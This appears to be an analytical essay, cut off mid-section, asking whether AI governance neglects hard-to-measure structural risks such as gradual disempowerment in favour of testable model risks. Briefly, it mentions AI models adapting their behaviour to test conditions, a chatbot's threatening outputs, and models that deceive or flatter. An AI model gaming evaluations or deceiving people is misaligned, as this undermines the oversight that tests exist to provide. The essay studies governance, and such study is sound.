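# Does AI governance favour what can be measured? Evaluations, structural risks and the search for proxies

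## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and public bodies meant to steer how AI is built and used. Much of it relies on testing. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) list the main instruments: benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring what a model can do; red teams, who attack a model to find its faults; and evaluation frameworks that certify safety and legal compliance before release. Critics say this reliance on testing gives priority to dangers that a test can find in a model and neglects those that build up slowly in a society.

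Cyberattack is a danger of the testable kind. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company behind ChatGPT believes that its new model Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level, once equipped with suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody had known about in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it move by move. OpenAI had written down in advance what follows from such a finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, a model at the High level stays unreleased until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well, whatever the release plans. (That is the wording of the policy's second version, which OpenAI was already rewriting in August,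 as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.)

In *AI governance beyond compliance*, Ravindra describes workplaces where software recommends decisions and staff approve them. Employees keep signing the decisions, but their confidence shifts to the automated output until disagreeing with the system begins to feel irrational. They remain accountable but become passive. If this happened across ministries, banks and hospitals, people could lose much of their influence over institutions they still formally run. There is no agreed test for this loss of influence, and no threshold at which anyone must act.

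The cyberattack case differs from the office case in having an established way for evidence to create obligations. The difference is not only that one has numbers, because OpenAI's Critical threshold is a sentence, and people have to judge whether the test results satisfy it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

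### Terms for models and terms for societies

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, used to inform a decision about it. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for example in cyberattack, at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which safety arguments from such tests often rely. The first is that a model that fails to show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it, and the second is that evaluators will see weaker precursor abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Even if both premises held perfectly, a test that found no dangerous capability would cover only one model's abilities, and would not show what happens once thousands of organisations adopt the model.

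The vocabulary of structural risk goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it for bad ends. Both categories direct attention to the last step of a causal chain, and so to making engineers more careful or policing users better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The example suggests a rough test. A cause is structural if a wiser or kinder person in the same position would have left the level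 of risk about the same.

Structural pressures can also lead to events that look like accidents. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive car would compare badly with its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

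A structural risk is one that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, rather than from one model's failure or one person's misuse. The Uber case suggests that the boundaries of this category are vague. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they are vague even if the label is reserved for risks with especially important structural causes. Researchers still use the category. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, adopts the 2019 version and matches it to part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The closest entries there are power centralisation and governance failure. A structural proposal is a proposed rule or institution that acts on ownership, power, competition or the human role in decisions,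 rather than on a model's test results. One example is a cap on the computing capacity one company may own.

In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The term is easily confused with "structural risk", but its definition starts from what a model can do.

Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands, here through AI. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change. A catastrophe requires both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wide diffusion of powerful systems is not automatically safe either.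 The risk is awkward to measure because a market share shows how much is in few hands, but not whether courts, voters or rivals could still take it back.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea most fully, in a six-step argument.

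The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. Explicit mechanisms, such as voting and consumer choice, help keep them serving those interests. There are also implicit mechanisms, which arise because these systems run on human labour and thought. Firms have to attract workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse, and ideas have needed human minds to spread. Because every society has depended on people in this way, the importance of that dependence is easy to miss.

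The third step removes it, because institutions rely less on people as AI does more of the work. Both kinds of mechanism then weaken, since workers who are no longer needed have little bargaining power and consumers without wages have little to spend. Fourth, wherever a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Fifth, the damage spreads from one system to another, since economic power brings political influence, political decisions change the rules of the economy, and culture shapes what people will accept from either. The last step is lock-in, which can happen without a coup or a rogue machine. The loss becomes effectively irreversible because people no longer hold the resources or positions they would need to reverse it.

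Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a partial precedent. Governments in these countries get much of their revenue from oil or other resources, so they depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports the third step better than the sixth. Norway draws heavily on oil but has remained a democracy, with institutions older than its oil industry. This suggests that arrangements made while a government still depends on its citizens can last for a good while after that dependence fades.

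*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions the opening premise. It argues that the framework assumes societies aligned well enough to notice and correct their mistakes, and that if this reading of the starting point is inaccurate, everything that depends on it, including any governance proposals, is in doubt. Losing one's usefulness also doesn't necessarily mean losing control. Shareholders and pensioners do no work for the companies they own, but the law still gives them a claim. The argument depends mainly on whether such claims would hold for a whole population against institutions that no longer needed it, and there is no clear historical precedent.

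No step in the story requires a model to malfunction or a user to break a rule. This matters for measurement because every system could pass every evaluation while the figures that institutions usually watch, such as output, cost and speed of service, improved. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process with indicators of human influence, and discuss why good ones are hard to build.

### Three claims in one complaint

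The complaint that governance favours the measurable combines three claims. The gap claim is that structural risks get less attention than their importance warrants. The cause claim is that they get less because they are hard to measure. This would be an example of measurability bias, which means giving a risk more or less attention than its importance warrants because of how easily people can measure it. The remedy claim is that better metrics would change how attention is allocated.

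Two findings would count against the gap claim. One is that well-informed people rate structural risks as minor, which would make modest attention appropriate. The other is that policy documents already cover these risks roughly in proportion to their rated importance, which researchers can check by counting.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the causal claim most directly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that most effects of AI on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so a policy that waits for evidence will neglect some problems simply because they are hard to study. Their example is bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but the model's choice of words and associations still shows subtler prejudice. This is decent evidence that measurability influences which problems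 engineers fix, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have other reasons for what they do.

Three kinds of case would count against the causal claim: structural conditions that statisticians have measured well for years but governments still leave alone, hard-to-measure dangers that governments address anyway, and testable dangers that they neglect. There is evidence of the third kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that fewer than 40% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing, red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing. The availability of a test therefore does not guarantee that a government will use it. This finding does not refute the comparative claim, though, since a country with weak testing may do even less about structural risks.

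The best case for the remedy claim is historical. *Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that "we can't regulate what we can't measure" and gives methane as an example. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. American regulators could set fuel-economy standards only because laboratory rigs that simulate road resistance gave them repeatable figures. Emissions trading likewise depended on continuous measurement of industrial carbon dioxide.

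A good measure that changed nothing would be evidence against the claim, and some cases in environmental and health policy come close. Casper and colleagues recall that in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industry interests cast doubt on the science and delayed regulation until long after it was needed. Climate change is also one of the cases where measurement helped, which seems right, because measurement made the rules possible but they still came late. The successes also had an identifiable thing to measure, such as methane coming out of a particular pipe. *Building technology to drive AI governance* concedes that the causal chain from carbon dioxide to warming was clear, and that it is less obvious what to track for AI.

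Some of the claims can be true while others are false. If AI governance neglects structural risks because powerful people profit from the neglect, the gap is real, but a new index may achieve little. A metric could also help where the lack of one didn't cause the neglect, by giving campaigners or courts something to cite.

### Other reasons for the same neglect

Six rival explanations fit the same broad pattern, and each makes a prediction that the measurability story does not.

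Two of these explanations concern who is responsible for structural risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts in successive rounds, traces lasting concentration of power to economies of scale in computing, self-reinforcing advantages, and feedback loops between commercial and political power. It places these within competition policy, labour protection and governance arrangements, outside the reach of developers' safety teams. Structural risks may therefore be no one's responsibility. If so, a risk should gain rules soon after an authority is formally put in charge of it, even if the metrics remain poor. Alternatively, general law may already cover these risks, and AI-specific documents may be the wrong place to look. In that case, the missing topics should appear in antitrust cases, employment law and election law, and the gap should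 shrink when researchers count those as well. Gradual disempowerment would remain exposed under either explanation, because it cuts across the remits of all these authorities.

Security framing may also explain why some AI risks get more attention than others. According to a TechTarget article, cyberattacks and weapons fit existing national security frameworks, and an American executive order on early government access to advanced models followed a scare about what one of them could do to software. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a related tendency to put visible crises before invisible structural risks. Visibility differs from measurability, since people can notice a major break-in before anyone has measured it, while a slow fall in wages' share of income is measurable but almost invisible. If the security explanation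 is right, a structural risk will win attention once officials recast it as a threat to the nation, even without a new metric.

Another possible explanation is conflict over who loses. Testing a model takes some of its developer's time and money, while a limit on ownership takes something from an identifiable holder, and measurement can't settle whether that holder ought to lose it. If this conflict drives the pattern, the more a proposal would redistribute, the more likely it should be to fail, even where the statistics are excellent. A narrower version of this explanation is that companies protect their own interests. Casper and colleagues note that large technology firms fund and write much AI research, and that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing chatbot's threatening behaviour in 2023. On this account, companies should support evaluations they run themselves and resist disclosing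 usage or market data, even where disclosure would cost less. This account also reverses the cause claim, since firms may make some structural risks hard to measure by withholding their records.

The last rival explanation is that the concepts are immature. Officials can hardly write a rule about a vaguely defined category. If this is right, attention should rise once definitions settle, even before any metric exists.

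Gasser and colleagues describe separate measures for an automated hiring system's accuracy, for equal selection rates across groups and for stability across data. Yet TechTarget counts fairness among the concerns that policymakers treat with far less urgency than security. If both are right, measurability does not explain the difference in urgency in this case. This is only one case, and the evidence about urgency is a trade publication's judgement.

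### What a usable proxy has to do

Nobody can measure human influence directly, so any metric for it will be a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a ministry could track how often its staff overrule an AI recommendation. Four tests show whether such a proxy could play the same role for structural risk that evaluations play for cyberattack.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. If staff overrule recommendations less often, they may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may have improved, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Tests of models have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks reflected a model's general capability more than anything else.

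A proxy must also be hard to game. Gasser and colleagues start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are assessed begin to work towards the metric instead of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. An AI model might also adapt to test conditions without any human instruction. Gaming can be much simpler than this. If a ministry were ordered to raise its overruling rate, staff could reverse a few trivial cases each day.

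The next standard is whether a problem can be attributed to someone who can act on it. Satellite images tie a methane leak to a particular operator, and crews now repair major leaks within days. The ministry's figure does reasonably well by this standard, since a minister could change the procedure. Labour's share of national income does badly because it can fall for a decade with no particular person to instruct.

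Finally, a proxy needs a level that triggers action. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures for AI ethics, finds that existing measures concentrate on a few well-established hazards and lack clear criteria for which readings indicate that a hazard is present or severe. OpenAI's thresholds state such criteria in words. For the overruling rate, somebody would have to defend a figure, say 2% or 10%, and explain what should happen if the rate falls below it. Publishing the figure would give everyone a target, so meeting the trigger test makes the gaming test harder to pass. Gasser and colleagues would respond by using several measures that constrain one another, and would have each one expire unless reviewers confirm that it still tracks what it was meant to track.

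## Theories of why testable risks are adopted first

If measurability causes neglect, a good test for one danger must somehow reduce the attention given to another. An older economic theory about how employers should pay workers with several tasks describes one way this can happen.

### Competition for effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying American schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. The usual models of the time could not represent the opponents' concern because they gave each worker a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gave the worker several tasks, some of which the employer could measure badly or not at all.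 In this model, pay affects how people divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose a safety institute divides its effort between testing models (e1) and studying structural risks (e2). The staff care about both, and each unit of either is worth 1 to them. Outsiders can judge only the testing, and they reward it with a bonus b per unit, which could be money, press coverage or a minister's interest. The cost of the effort is

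cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The first term makes each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The second links the tasks, so that work on one makes the other harder if k is positive, perhaps because the same few people do both, and easier if k is negative.

Staff add effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its cost, so 1 + b = e1 + k·e2 for testing and 1 = e2 + k·e1 for structural work. The solution is

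e1 = (1 + b − k) / (1 − k²)

e2 = (1 − k(1 + b)) / (1 − k²)

| k | Bonus b | Testing (e1) | Structural work (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When k is 0.5, the bonus doubles testing and halves structural work, even though nobody at the institute cares any less about structural risks. A bonus of 1 would end structural work. When k is −0.5, the same bonus increases both kinds of work.

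If the test is perfectly accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution for the best bonus reduces here to B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values to the public of an extra unit of testing and of structural work. With k at 0.5, the best bonus is zero when structural work is worth twice as much as testing. If structural work is worth more than that, the public would do better to discourage testing. k reflects only how the two activities interact in their costs. Tests and structural research may well do more good together than apart, but that wouldn't make k negative.

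So whether evaluations crowd out structural work or support it depends on the sign of k, which theory can't determine. Either sign is plausible. A small team testing a model due for release in two weeks has no time for structural work. But an institute that has negotiated access to a company's usage records to look for misuse already has much of what it needs to study how far people defer to the system. Staffing and budget records from before and after the rewards for testing rose would help settle the question.

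Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest avoiding the problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Staff in a separate office for structural risks would keep working on them however the rewards for testing changed. But the office would still compete with the testers for the ministry's budget, so the conflict might only shift from staff time to funding.

The evidence they cite for the model comes from firms. Among makers of electronic components, how hard a company found it to measure each person's sales best predicted whether it employed its own sales force. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The model applies more loosely to a safety institute, because these employers design their contracts with some care, whereas nobody designs the mix of headlines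 and ministerial interest that rewards the institute.

### Institutions that need numbers

In the multitask model, whether a task is measurable is fixed from the start. But historians of quantification have found that institutions create measures themselves, usually under pressure. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, traces cost-benefit analysis to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, then sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's figures. They made the Corps explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and the interest rate it had assumed.

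Rival agencies caused worse trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit. The agencies calculated the benefits differently and got contradictory answers. They fought openly for more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods would prevent another such fight, and they increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

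Porter argues that the Army Corps of Engineers relied on quantitative rules because powerful opponents had made its judgement suspect and rules were easier to defend, not simply because engineers like to quantify. He describes a similar conflict over American accounting. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that reading a company's books was an art of interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. For Porter, an elite profession is one that society allows to use discretion, so heavy reliance on calculation is a sign of a profession's weakness.

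AI safety institutes fit this description fairly well. They are new, they generally advise rather than regulate, and they examine companies that know more about their products than the institutes do. A test score is easier to defend to an angry company than a judgement about where society is heading. If this is why institutes prefer tests, better-protected bodies such as courts should be more willing to act on structural risks without a metric. This prediction differs from that of the simple measurability theory.

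Porter's history also makes it harder to argue that some risks are inherently hard to measure. It is not obvious how to count the value of a flood that never happens, but agencies developed conventions for doing so because rivals forced them to. The shortage of metrics for structural risks may therefore partly reflect a lack of demand for them. Even with such metrics, disagreements may persist, as they did in the Kings River dispute, where both sides had numbers.

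The accounting scholar Michael Power extended this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Organisations that expect an audit reorganise their work to leave a trail auditors can follow, and auditors may then examine the system of controls more closely than the work itself. If a law required ministries to prove that people oversee their AI systems, a ministry could add a sign-off box to each form, and an auditor could confirm that every box was signed. The ministry would pass even if its employees signed whatever the software recommended, as the passive employees Ravindra describes do.

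Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, look at who makes the choices inside a test. A technical standard is a way of doing something that experts settle by consensus and a recognised body usually publishes. In most industries, people debate the standard first and then test whether products meet it. In AI the tests come first, and policymakers treat them as the standard. Companies now often decide whose harms count and which languages and social groups to include while designing benchmarks for their own products, outside any procedure for hearing from other people.

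Abdu and Jacobs cite testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He said that the science of testing AI was much less developed than that of testing aircraft and cars, and asked for public money for measurement. In their view, this argument provides a reason for delay and puts the industry's own experts at the centre of whatever follows. His description of the science could still be accurate. Their evidence is mainly about how companies and governments talk, which explains how testing gained its authority but can't show that this authority caused any structural proposal to fail.

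They want governments to keep using evaluations, but they want experts in the harm concerned and the people affected to help agree on goals before the tests. This order is hard to follow for structural risks, because no public body has agreed how much influence people should keep over an economy or a ministry.

### Risks that leaders can understand

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, focuses on understanding instead of measurement. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the system or allow its release anyway. Dai says this distinction simplifies a spectrum.

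He argues that if leaders are waiting for the legible problems to be solved before release, solving one brings release closer and leaves less time for the others. Work on a highly legible problem may therefore do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or even make one more likely. By the same reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Testing could harm structural work in this way whatever the value of k. Even if an institute's tests and structural research supported each other perfectly, the tests might remove the last objection to release that a company's leaders recognised. The company would then release its system before the structural research had produced anything usable.

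Dai's argument assumes that leaders will stop for problems they understand. One commenter on the post doubted this, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler", though a single contract is weak evidence. OpenAI's written thresholds commit it to holding back a model for certain dangers, which gives Dai's assumption some support, but only for the kind of danger that already has a test.

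The same commenter asked for examples and raised the possibility that a problem's legibility is a reasonably good guide to its importance, in which case Dai would be directing scarce researchers to obscure questions. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists several problems, including the risk that advanced AI systems will coordinate so well that economies of scale grow and wealth and power concentrate. The list clarifies which problems he means, but it can't show that the obscure problems are the important ones.

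Legibility is different from measurability. Anyone can understand the risk of a general seizing a capital with obedient machines, even though no test gives its probability. An index of market concentration can be exact to two decimal places and still mean very little to a minister. If adoption depends on legibility, campaigners might get further with a clear explanation or a vivid case than with a new metric, which would help mainly by making the problem easier to explain.

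### How much evidence a rule should need

Policymakers can understand a danger and still ask for proof. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues collect these and similar statements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors accept that policy should respond to risks, but hold that "highly committal" rules need a high standard of evidence.

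This position is sensible, because a strict rule based on a wrong guess can do damage for years and is hard for officials to withdraw. Casper and colleagues don't dispute the value of evidence, but they object that researchers haven't picked their questions at random. One resulting bias is the neglect of what is hard to measure. Another is a focus on dangers with precedents. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount the warnings. Researchers' interests also influence what they study. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, reports that only 2% of 100 prominent AI papers in one analysis mentioned any negative potential of the technology, though those papers date from 2008 to 2019.

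Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had for-profit ties that it did not disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. Their comparison with the tobacco industry also has limits. As Hiscott observes, some leading figures in AI draw attention to the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives rarely did. A cynic might say that these AI figures want to look like the only people able to manage those dangers.

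The SB 1047 dispute fits badly with the idea that demands for evidence favour testable risks over structural ones. Mass casualties from a model's misuse are among the main risks that evaluations test for, yet the bill's opponents found the evidence insufficient. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but the opponents were asking for evidence of harm. By that standard, the evidence would be stronger for a structural change that has begun to appear in employment figures than for an attack that nobody has carried out. High demands for evidence seem to favour harms that have recently begun over future ones, whether the risks are testable or structural.

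Casper and colleagues propose to break the deadlock by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce information and cost little. The paper lists fifteen process goals, including registers of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

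They acknowledge that the amount of computing power behind a model is a poor guide to its danger, but they defend computing thresholds as a trigger for registration because, at worst, a few companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. This reasoning is useful for the search for proxies because it shows that how good a proxy has to be depends on what it triggers. A rough indicator of concentrated power might be enough to require a company to report its holdings, even if it is not yet good enough to justify breaking the company up.

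However, most of the fifteen goals concern individual developers and their models, so they would produce much evidence about systems but little about the institutions that come to depend on them. The main exception is a duty to monitor and report a model's use and effects after release. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, five had an AI governance institute but only the EU had such a duty. Governments had set up institutes to test models before adopting the measure on the list most likely to detect slow effects on society.

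### When measurement made rules possible

The methane leaks, fuel-economy tests and carbon permits described earlier are part of a broader argument that technology helps drive regulation. People who build tools for evaluating AI make this argument and stand to benefit from it, but they can cite many historical examples.

Governments can use measurement to see where things are heading. The Keeling curve, a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, became a foundation of climate policy, along with global temperature readings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tests showed how fast the virus was spreading, and doctors and governments acted on the results. Measurement can also make enforcement possible. Since laboratories began routinely sequencing the genes of bacteria found in food, investigators have been able to trace outbreaks to their source and regulators to target recalls.

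Cheaper technology can help as much as better measurement. Subsidised depots proved that there was a market for pasteurised milk, commercial investment brought the price down, and safe milk became standard. Mandatory pasteurisation has since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Cheap vaccines eased the conflict between controlling COVID-19 and keeping the economy open. Solar panels and wind turbines became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of them, until clean power could beat the alternatives on price.

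Applied to AI, the argument is that oversight lacks reproducible tests as well as political will. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to use standardised evaluation methods, but without tests that others can reproduce, each developer largely defines its own measurements and officials struggle to compare the results. Companies already advertise their places on leaderboards of chatbot quality, and public scores could also lead them to compete over how seldom their models deceive or flatter people. Cheaper testing would make oversight routine, and secure methods of access could let auditors examine a model without learning trade secrets.

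This is persuasive for risks that sit inside a model. Structural risks differ from the historical cases in several ways. First, the historical instruments served aims that people already held. A fuel-economy rig was useful because lawmakers wanted cars to burn less fuel, and nobody needed persuading that food poisoning was bad. Abdu and Jacobs find this sequence missing in AI. It is much less clear that a ministry is harmed when its staff accept more of a computer's recommendations.

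Climate science also complicates the claim that measurement comes first. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that early researchers on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The predictions led people to look for it. An argument about a mechanism, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues make for gradual disempowerment, may therefore have to persuade people before there is much to measure.

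Costs raise a deeper difficulty. Cheap solar power helped because market incentives began to favour what the public wanted, and even proponents of the measurement argument think cheap wind and solar are probably the largest cause of falling emissions. With gradual disempowerment, market incentives favour the opposite. Institutions stop relying on people because AI does the work for less, so each fall in the price of AI strengthens the incentive to replace them. The closest equivalent to pasteurisation would be a way of keeping people involved that cost less than leaving them out, and it is hard to think of one.

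The COVID-19 example applies to AI better than the others. Governments used infection rates to decide when to act, even though an infection rate describes a whole population and no single offender is responsible for it. A measure of lost human influence might be used in the same way, even if nobody could trace the loss to a particular company. But officials in the pandemic could see within weeks whether a policy was working, whereas a decline in human influence over twenty years would outlast most of the governments monitoring it.

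Finally, the measuring tools this argument recommends for AI mostly concern models: how long a task an AI agent can complete alone, how it behaves under test, and how much computing power went into training it. Estimates of training costs are a partial exception, because they show who can afford to compete. Funders who followed the advice as it stands would get better tests for risks that can already be tested.

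### A model of attention and decay

None of these theories explains why neglect might become permanent. Sahoo tries to explain it with a mathematical model of government around 2049, after AI with general abilities has arrived. The model concerns policy myopia, his term for the preference for visible crises described earlier, and combines three mechanisms.

The first of three mechanisms, each of which strengthens the others, is salience capture. AI systems that select information to hold attention favour sudden and emotional events, and institutions direct money and staff to those events. This leads to the second mechanism, a capacity cascade, in which each crisis takes analysts and funds away from prevention until the institution can no longer plan far ahead. The third is value lock-in, in which AI systems keep pursuing the aims that people gave them at one moment in history, while the officials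 who might have challenged those aims have lost the skill to do so.

One equation carries most of the argument. Human capacity, C, means an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. From one year to the next it changes as follows:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δ·D − α)

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is the additional loss in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With these values, an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. In a second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls and as public outrage grows.

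With these values, capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years if decay is slower and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Standard safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging an AI system's decisions, delay the outcome but do not prevent it. Sahoo considers the conclusion robust because capacity falls below that point in every scenario.

The decline in capacity isn't a robust result in any useful sense, because the equation has no term, such as hiring, training or reform, that can increase capacity. Capacity holds steady only if the institution delegates nothing and keeps its judgement in constant use, and otherwise it shrinks. Varying δ and α changes the speed of a decline that the equation already assumes. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

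The timing depends on two rates, δ and α, which Sahoo bases on evidence from other fields. For δ, Sahoo uses knowledge lost when manufacturers outsource work, the privatisation of British prisons, Pentagon contracting, and experiments in which people correct an AI system's decisions. For α, the sources are research on fading skills and on organisations' memory. Government by highly capable AI may resemble some of these cases, but nobody could have measured either rate in that setting yet.

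The conversion from those studies is also shaky, so the dates are best read as illustrations. Sahoo supports an annual α of 8% to 12% with figures that include losses of 10% to 20% a month, but a loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. The reference for that monthly decay is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which suggests that it may not support the figure.

Sahoo looks for historical support in the American federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He also describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending. The dollar figures and the percentages can't both be right, because $92 billion is 52% of about $177 billion, and the federal budget is trillions of dollars. Perhaps the percentages refer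 only to the categories he counted. Even if the decline is real, AI had little to do with federal budgeting for most of those years, so the decline could support the idea that crises draw money away from prevention, but not the part of the theory that concerns AI.

Sahoo's five proposed indicators don't depend on the equation and may prove more useful. One is the gap between the time people take to decide and the time AI systems take to recommend, although that gap would widen whenever the machines got faster, even if people had lost nothing. Another is how often people challenge the recommendations, which has the same ambiguity as the overruling rate discussed earlier. A third, whether institutions can still coordinate without AI, would require something like a drill to measure. A fourth, drift towards outcomes that no constituency has endorsed, would require a record of what people had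 endorsed. The most practical indicator compares how long experts stay in prevention work and in agencies that respond to crises. A personnel office could calculate it from existing records and learn whether prevention was losing its experienced people, though not whether AI was the reason.

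## Counts of policy documents set against expert ratings of risk

Testing the gap claim requires measuring both how much attention each risk gets and how much it matters. MIT's FutureTech group and its collaborators have produced both measures using the same list of 24 AI risks, so the results can be compared risk by risk.

### Attention in 684 federal documents

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured attention in 684 American federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The archive holds most federal laws and regulations on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, most executive orders since then and a selection of agency papers. Hung and colleagues kept those whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between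 January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

An earlier MIT project had used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score every document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A score of 1 means the document never mentions the risk. A score of 2, "minimal coverage", means a few sentences at most and no specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", means the document sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The text must also deal with the risk itself. For instance, a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't count as covering governance failure unless it explains how such a board might fail.

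The project chose this model after comparing several with human reviewers on six documents. That is a small trial for a system that then made more than 16,000 judgements about the federal documents alone. A difference between 20 documents and 200 would remain even if the model had made many mistakes, but a difference between one and three might not.

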